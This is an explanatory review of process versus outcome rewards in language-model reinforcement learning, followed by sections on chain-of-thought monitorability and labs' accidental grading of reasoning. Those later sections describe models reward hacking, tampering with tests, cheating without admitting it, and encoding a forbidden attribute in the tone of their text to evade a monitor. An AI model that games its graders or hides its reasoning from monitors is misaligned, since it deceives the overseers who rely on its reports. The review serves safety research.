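When a program can check the answer, a developer may not need step scores. In the experiments described so far, gates and rubrics often improved on outcome-only training, but usually by only a few percentage points. DeepSeek tried a PRM while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

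An appendix to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

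The team still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation. The appendix gives no figures for this, so it is an experienced team's judgment rather than a measured comparison. The team also warns that its failure doesn't show PRMs can't work. The second and third reasons fit the evidence on scorers and reward hacking, although "inevitably" seems too strong, since some of the gated methods stayed stable for as long as researchers trained them.

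According to an updated version of the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage based rewards only on fixed rules that checked the answer, the format and the language. A later stage added a learned reward model for general tasks.

DeepSeek has kept outcome rewards wherever a program can check the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes GRPO with a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a language model scores each response against rubrics specific to the prompt. An experimental variant also used DeepSeekMath-V2's proof data and reward method, so the company returned to grading written reasoning where there was no answer to match.

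For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek again used rules or tests to score tasks that are easy to check. On other tasks, the model being trained also grades attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. In describing this grader, DeepSeek doesn't say whether it scores individual steps. The company also replaced one stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes a response and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. This gives feedback on every token, but the feedback measures how closely the model matches the teacher, not whether its steps are valid.

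*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments. DeepSeek apparently sees more to gain there than in new ways of assigning credit. But one developer's choices don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reward steps.

### Two experiments with small models

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a more specific failure in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model has to work out the price of a restaurant dish from the relations between dish prices. Half of these puzzles are missing a relation, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the second, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if–then statements.

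On the price puzzles, GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for exactly half of the puzzles. A rough calculation suggests why. Before training, the largest model was right on 18.9% of the unanswerable puzzles but only 0.7% of the answerable ones. If these rates held for every puzzle, about 65% of the groups of five answers to an unanswerable puzzle would contain both right and wrong ones, compared with only 3% for an answerable puzzle. Nearly all of the training signal would then favor "Unknown".

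Step rewards look like an obvious remedy, and the team tried many versions:

- They split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, at line breaks or at explicit tags.
- They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or gave the reasoning a weighted mix of both rewards.
- They scored steps with a language model as judge, with a rule that compared intermediate values with the true ones, or with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

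None of these rewards gave a useful signal for any model on either task. The team found it very hard to design a reward for each step, and rewards that seemed plausible for one task didn't suit the other. They report no figures for these attempts, so it is unclear whether the rewards were noisy, too weak or easy to exploit.

Other remedies did work. Adding a correct worked solution to every group raised the largest model's accuracy on the price puzzles from 50.0% to 65.7%, and training on easier puzzles first raised it to 94.1%. The model could evidently learn the task once right answers turned up often enough. (The smallest model stayed at 50.0% even after the easier puzzles.)

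The failure of the rule for intermediate values is surprising, because a similar rule brought a large gain in accuracy elsewhere. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with groups of five. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The total reward was

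R = λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome.

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and checked on 45 of them whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

| Training | Right answers (%) | Well-formed reasoning (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13 | 25 |
| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 53.75 | 18 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.30 | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.40 | – |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.10 | 27 |
| Process only (λ = 1) | 63.73 | 10 |

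Training on process rewards alone produced the most correct answers but the worst reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, it also produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference, but the paper's measurements show the opposite. The process-only model's solutions often repeated steps or contradicted themselves, and they differed from the reference length by about 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model. Replacing a tenth of the process reward with an outcome reward lowered accuracy by less than three points and was accompanied by much better reasoning.

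The comparison also doesn't fully separate process from outcome. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the "process only" reward partly rewards correct answers. The gain may not carry over to other setups, since rewards for verifiable claims didn't raise accuracy in the GSM8K experiment from *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Palandye and colleagues attribute the dip at λ = 0.1 to conflicting signals, but it could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

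### Agents that take many actions

Step rewards have produced their best results with agents that find out whether they succeeded only after many actions. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that household tasks are well suited to studying which actions deserve credit, because success often depends on a few critical actions among many preparatory or redundant ones.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on two such benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the agent has up to 50 actions to complete a household task described in text, such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 actions to find and buy a product that matches an instruction.

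Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, the system asks it whether each action made progress toward completing the task. The team didn't train this model or give it any step labels, though it does see whether the attempt succeeded. If it gives an action the probability p, the action's credit is

c = (p − mean of p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1),

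where the mean and standard deviation cover all the actions in the group. The method multiplies c by a weight and adds it to the usual advantage. Suppose the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.2. Opening a fridge, with p = 0.40, then gets +1.25, and an action that has no effect, with p = 0.06, gets −0.45. Because the divisor can't fall below 0.1, tiny differences between scores stay small.

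There is no gate, so useful actions in failed attempts can earn positive credit. This matters most at the start of training. In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 household groups and 14 of 16 shopping groups.

The table shows success rates in percent. GiGPO and GraphGPO also give credit to single actions, but they derive it from outcomes by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation.

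| Method | Household, 60 rounds | Household, 150 rounds | Household, new rooms, 150 rounds | Shopping, 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1 | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO + simple rule | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 72.1 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 44.3 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 80.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | – | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO + DM-PRM | – | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

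DM-PRM improved on GRPO by 23.7 points in familiar rooms, 29.2 in new ones and 13.1 in the shop. But GiGPO, which has no step scorer, improved on GRPO by 20.0 points in familiar rooms. Most of the final gain on household tasks therefore seems to come from giving each action its own credit, wherever that credit comes from. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO or GraphGPO brought between 2 and 7 more points. Its advantage was much larger early on, although the results after 60 rounds come from single runs.

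The simple rule in the table gave every action a score of 1 unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine things, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded far less often than with GRPO alone, even though it still received the outcome reward.

Good scores can also teach the wrong behavior if training compares them badly. An untrained shopping agent mostly buys the wrong products, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching 0.46. Comparing every action with the group's overall mean taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The team fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases, searches only with searches, and so on. They chose this comparison and the weight of the credit after short pilot runs on WebShop, so a new task may need similar adjustments.

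In the standard WebShop setup, most test goals are also used in training. DM-PRM still outperformed GRPO on goals that were not used in training.

### Checking searches against documents

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) studied questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia, often more than once. A lucky search can lead to the right answer through a claim the documents don't support. So they had a 32-billion-parameter model judge whether each step was logical and grounded in the retrieved text, then trained a smaller PRM on about 31,700 attempts labeled this way.

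PRO-Step builds a tree of possible next steps and values each by combining the PRM's score with the quality of the final answers the step leads to. It then trains the policy to prefer the better of two alternative steps, rather than using the PRM as a live reward. Since the policy doesn't keep adapting to the PRM over a long run of reinforcement learning, it has fewer chances to exploit the PRM.

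With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRO-Step averaged 34.5% exactly matching answers across five benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1, which was trained on outcomes. Without the PRM, PRO-Step reached 32.7%, so the PRM accounts for 1.8 points. PRO-Step's largest lead over Search-R1 was 9.2 points, on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the version without the PRM already led by 6.5 points. As with the household agents, comparing alternative steps by their outcomes produced part of the gain, and judging the steps added more.

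How the policy learned from the judgments mattered even more than having them. Training it on separate right-or-wrong labels for each step, instead of on pairs, lowered the average to 28.0%, well below Search-R1's.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The next table compares the tasks. The gain is the difference in percentage points between the main step-based method and outcome-only training.

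| Task | Success before training | Typical length | Scorer's extra information | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 7.6% | Up to 50 actions | Judgment of an outside model | 23.7 |
| Shopping | 4.4% | Up to 15 actions | Judgment of an outside model | 13.1 |
| Grade-school math | 33.1% | Mostly 2–6 calculations | Reference solutions | 10.0 |
| Retrieval | 23.8%, with a single search | Often 1–2 searches | Retrieved documents | 2.5 |
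| Price puzzles | 0.7% if answerable | 5–14 deductions | Judge or true values, in some versions | None |

**Initial success rate.** Step rewards can help most when a policy rarely succeeds, because outcomes alone then give it little to learn from. Part of the benefit is faster learning, so longer training on outcomes alone could close some of the gap. On household tasks, DM-PRM's lead over GRPO fell from 35 points after 60 rounds to 24 after 150. But the price puzzles show that a low success rate doesn't guarantee a gain from step rewards, and that easier problems or worked solutions may help more. Large models may need less help of any kind. DeepSeek's early outcome-based training brought no meaningful gains on AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked well with much larger ones.

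When a model learns from a single reward at the end, the number of tokens in its response is probably less important than the number of separate decisions and how many of them are wasted. Cheng and colleagues warn that this kind of training can become less efficient as responses get longer, but DeepSeek-R1 learned from outcomes and uses an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per contest problem. In one household task, the agent trained with DM-PRM finished in nine actions, while the agents trained with GRPO and GiGPO used all 50 allowed actions without finishing.

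**Natural boundaries.** DeepSeek's first objection hardly applies to agents, because each action and the response to it form an obvious step. Clear boundaries aren't enough, though. The price puzzles also break down into single deductions, but tagging them didn't help.

Whether the step rewards add new information seems to matter most. The decision model could distinguish useful actions from idle ones, which the simple rule couldn't. In the retrieval experiments, PRMs that judged only the reasoning often selected worse answers than a majority vote, and did worse as the number of candidates grew. Weighting the vote by the scores of the PRM that also checked the documents improved on the plain majority vote. A small policy has a lot to learn from an outside judge, so these gains would probably shrink as the policy approached the judge's ability.

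Judging steps by whether they "made progress" suits an agent's actions, but the steps of a written proof must also be justified. The household and shopping results are therefore good evidence that step rewards can improve success, but weak evidence that they make reasoning sounder.

DM-PRM does well when methods are compared at equal computation. Successful attempts end sooner, so its runs on household tasks took less time than GRPO's (59.9 hours against 69.9 in one comparison), and the decision model cost less than $20 per run. The evidence from PRO-Step is weaker. It used 5,000 training questions where Search-R1 reports about 170,000, but it also had to label thousands of attempts with a larger model, train a PRM and search a tree for each question. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the total computation, and the extra computation was one of DeepSeek's main objections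 to PRMs.

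## Does rewarding written steps make them a worse record of the model's reasoning?

People also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached a result and whether it was planning something it shouldn't. For this reason, some safety researchers want to reward the steps so that models work in ways people understand, while others want to leave the steps unrewarded so that they stay informative.

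### The case for supervising process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organization building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising how AI systems work rather than what they achieve. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, an AI system could divide a task into steps that people understand and can supervise directly.

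Ought gives two reasons for supervising a system's steps rather than its outcomes. Many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, offer no outcomes to train on. And a system trained on outcomes will eventually game the measure if, say, corrupting a sensor is easier than doing the job. If people approve only steps whose purpose they can see, a system gains less from methods they would reject. Ought also expects constant pressure to return to training on outcomes, because training the whole system on an overall metric nearly always improves that metric, even as the separate steps lose their meaning.

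Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all later ones. MONA credits it with

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its consequences. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

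In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalizing any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. If a right decision earns 1 point, a rewrite that secretly passes on the nationality can earn 0.3 points more on average than one that passes on only the cash flow. Ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, credits the rewrite with those extra points.

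The team trained five models with each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models scored higher than is possible without information about the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The models had encoded the nationality in the tone of the rewrite. They described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". When the team changed only the nationality, these models' scores fell sharply. The models trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing it made no difference.

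The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The incentive came from the outcome reward, and the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden nationality returned. They therefore rule out step labels based on sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. An outcome gate also conflicts with MONA, because it makes the reward for early steps depend on the final check. Giving up MONA for the gate seems worthwhile for a mathematics problem with a known answer, since the model can't change the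 answer key. MONA makes more sense where early actions can corrupt the outcome check, as when a model writes the tests for its own program.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, so a fluent but unjustified step could still win approval. And it may stop a model from finding good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

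### What a penalty on the reasoning teaches

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, sets out the opposing argument. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. When training rewards only the outcome, this reasoning is under little pressure to look good, so it can show things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have often stated this in their chain of thought, for instance by writing "Let's hack". In July 2026, OpenAI reported that several frontier models, while still in training, had reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

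A developer who finds such text may be tempted to penalize it. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a programming task. Two are honest, and one of them passes the tests. The other two pass by tampering with the tests, but only one of these mentions the tampering in its reasoning. Passing earns 1 point, and a monitor takes the point away if the reasoning admits to cheating. GRPO then gives these advantages:

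| Reward | Honest, fails | Honest, passes | Cheats openly | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Outcome and penalty | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

The penalty discourages open cheating, so if silent cheating is rare at first, total cheating may decline for a while. But training now reinforces silent cheating more strongly than before, and as strongly as honest success. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong pressure on the reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it.

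Leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't guarantee a complete record either. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training on outcomes may cause the written reasoning to drift from readable language. *Do models say what they learn?*, which describes itself as incomplete research, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to approve loans according to a single attribute, such as nationality. The model learned to decide by that attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

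Current models seem bad at disguising their reasoning on purpose. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an OpenAI study found that reasoning models almost always fail when they try to steer their chain of thought deliberately. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can train a model to hide its reasoning without deliberate control. In the example above, this only requires that some attempts happen not to mention the cheating.

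### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought of its reasoning models during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some of the company's training runs did so anyway. Graders had seen the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models, but not that of GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss in monitors' ability to detect misconduct from the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and built an automated system to detect when reasoning is graded by accident.

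Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw an early draft, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same. But the review describes how the training could still have done harm without changing either result. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model might then learn to stop mentioning it, while every overall measure stayed the same. These cases would be 0.015 × 0.001 of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review mistakenly gives a figure ten times as high.) Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of such goals at roughly 3%.

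Anthropic's lapses were more frequent. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 commentary, quotes the company's estimates of how many training episodes exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation:

| Model | Episodes exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

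Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more of these leaks after thinking it had removed almost all of them. According to Zvi, the company believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. OpenAI's finding of no clear damage therefore may not hold in general.

Simple checks might have caught the larger leaks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the reward function's input. When it was written, the estimate for Mythos Preview was still 8% of episodes, which would make the chance of missing the problem 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But 100 examples would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing an earlier error in training Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.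 A more thorough test is to change only the reasoning in many attempts and see whether the reward changes.

Both companies still monitor their models. OpenAI has published a set of monitorability tests and added results to the safety reports for several models, much as Korbak and colleagues recommended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for higher-risk training environments, which the company modified so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

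### Does the worry extend to rewards for valid steps?

Korbak and colleagues list rewards for valid reasoning among the kinds of training that might make a chain of thought less faithful. They don't reject such rewards, and think a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. But a reward for validity that improves the text also improves the result, because a sound proof is valuable however the model found it. A penalty for bad intentions, by contrast, can remove an admission of cheating, which is valuable only as evidence, without making the cheating any less harmful.

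Even so, a reward for validity could make the text a worse record of the model's reasoning. Suppose a model remembers the answer to the earlier product problem and justifies it only "by symmetry". If a step scorer penalizes the gap, the model may learn to add the missing proof. The solution would then be sound, but it would no longer contain the miracle step, which can help a reader notice that the answer came from memory rather than from the written steps.

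*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, from coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. The added proof improves both by ordinary mathematical standards, because a reader can now derive the answer from the text. But neither measure shows whether the model itself derived the answer that way.

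There is also some evidence that step rewards can make a model's answers more consistent with its written reasoning. In the GSM8K experiment by Kim, Wang and colleagues, answers matched the written conclusion much more often when the team also rewarded checkable claims. This consistency does not show whether the text reveals misconduct. None of these studies directly tests whether rewarding valid steps makes misconduct harder to detect, so it is still a guess that Baker and colleagues' result applies to mathematical step rewards.

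The conflict should be smaller if the model reasons in a private scratchpad and writes a separate solution for the reader. A grader can then check every step of the solution while leaving the scratchpad unrewarded. OpenAI compares unrewarded reasoning to private human thought, which nobody punishes. Many of the small models in the earlier experiments did not separate the two, so step rewards applied to the only reasoning they wrote.

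But the separation isn't complete, because the same network usually writes both the scratchpad and the answer. Training it to write agreeable answers can therefore also change the scratchpad, and Redwood Research says researchers have observed this effect. It currently guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic's don't sharply distinguish the scratchpad from the answer. If so, the accidental grading mattered less than ordinary training on the answers.

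### Training solutions to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training can make written solutions easier to check. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore also make reasoning harder to read.

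The team then trained two models in alternating rounds. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A much larger prover wrote solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones when told to be helpful and wrong ones when told to be sneaky. The sneaky solutions gave the next verifier harder examples to learn from.

One of the rewards they tried was an outcome gate. A helpful solution earned the verifier's score V if its answer was right and −2 if it was wrong. Another reward put more weight on convincing the verifier. It subtracted the average score of the prover's solutions to the problem, gave −1 to every solution that wasn't above average, and gave the rest their centered score, with a minus sign if the answer was wrong. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions:

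| | Right, convincing | Right, unconvincing | Wrong, convincing | Wrong, unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score V | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward with the gate | 1.4 | 0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reward favoring conviction | 1.0 | −1 | −0.6 | −1 |

The reward that favors convincing solutions scores a convincing wrong solution above an unconvincing right one. A gate should prevent this, yet training went better with that reward than with the gate. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the gate, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors. They also may not have found the best settings for the gate, and they didn't test the solutions it produced on people. So the result is weak evidence against outcome gates in general, especially where the scorer doesn't learn from the policy's solutions.

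When the reward favored conviction, the helpful prover became much more accurate than at the start, and people could judge its solutions about as well as before training. It remained less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a gap the team calls a legibility tax. The small verifier could have as little as a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a tenth of that made training unstable, while one as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round and left the solutions hard to read.

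*DeepSeekMath-V2* later alternated between prover and verifier in a similar way for much harder proofs, but it relied on expert marks and meta-verification instead of a sneaky prover. In both cases, a solution that is easy to check needn't show how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an explanation of the model's reasoning, and note that a model can have either without the other.

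They also think their experiment may overstate the legibility tax, because the model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. They propose letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the first model's scratchpad into a readable proof. The rewards for readability would then change only the second model. A monitor looking for misconduct would still have to read the first model's scratchpad, which might be hard to follow.
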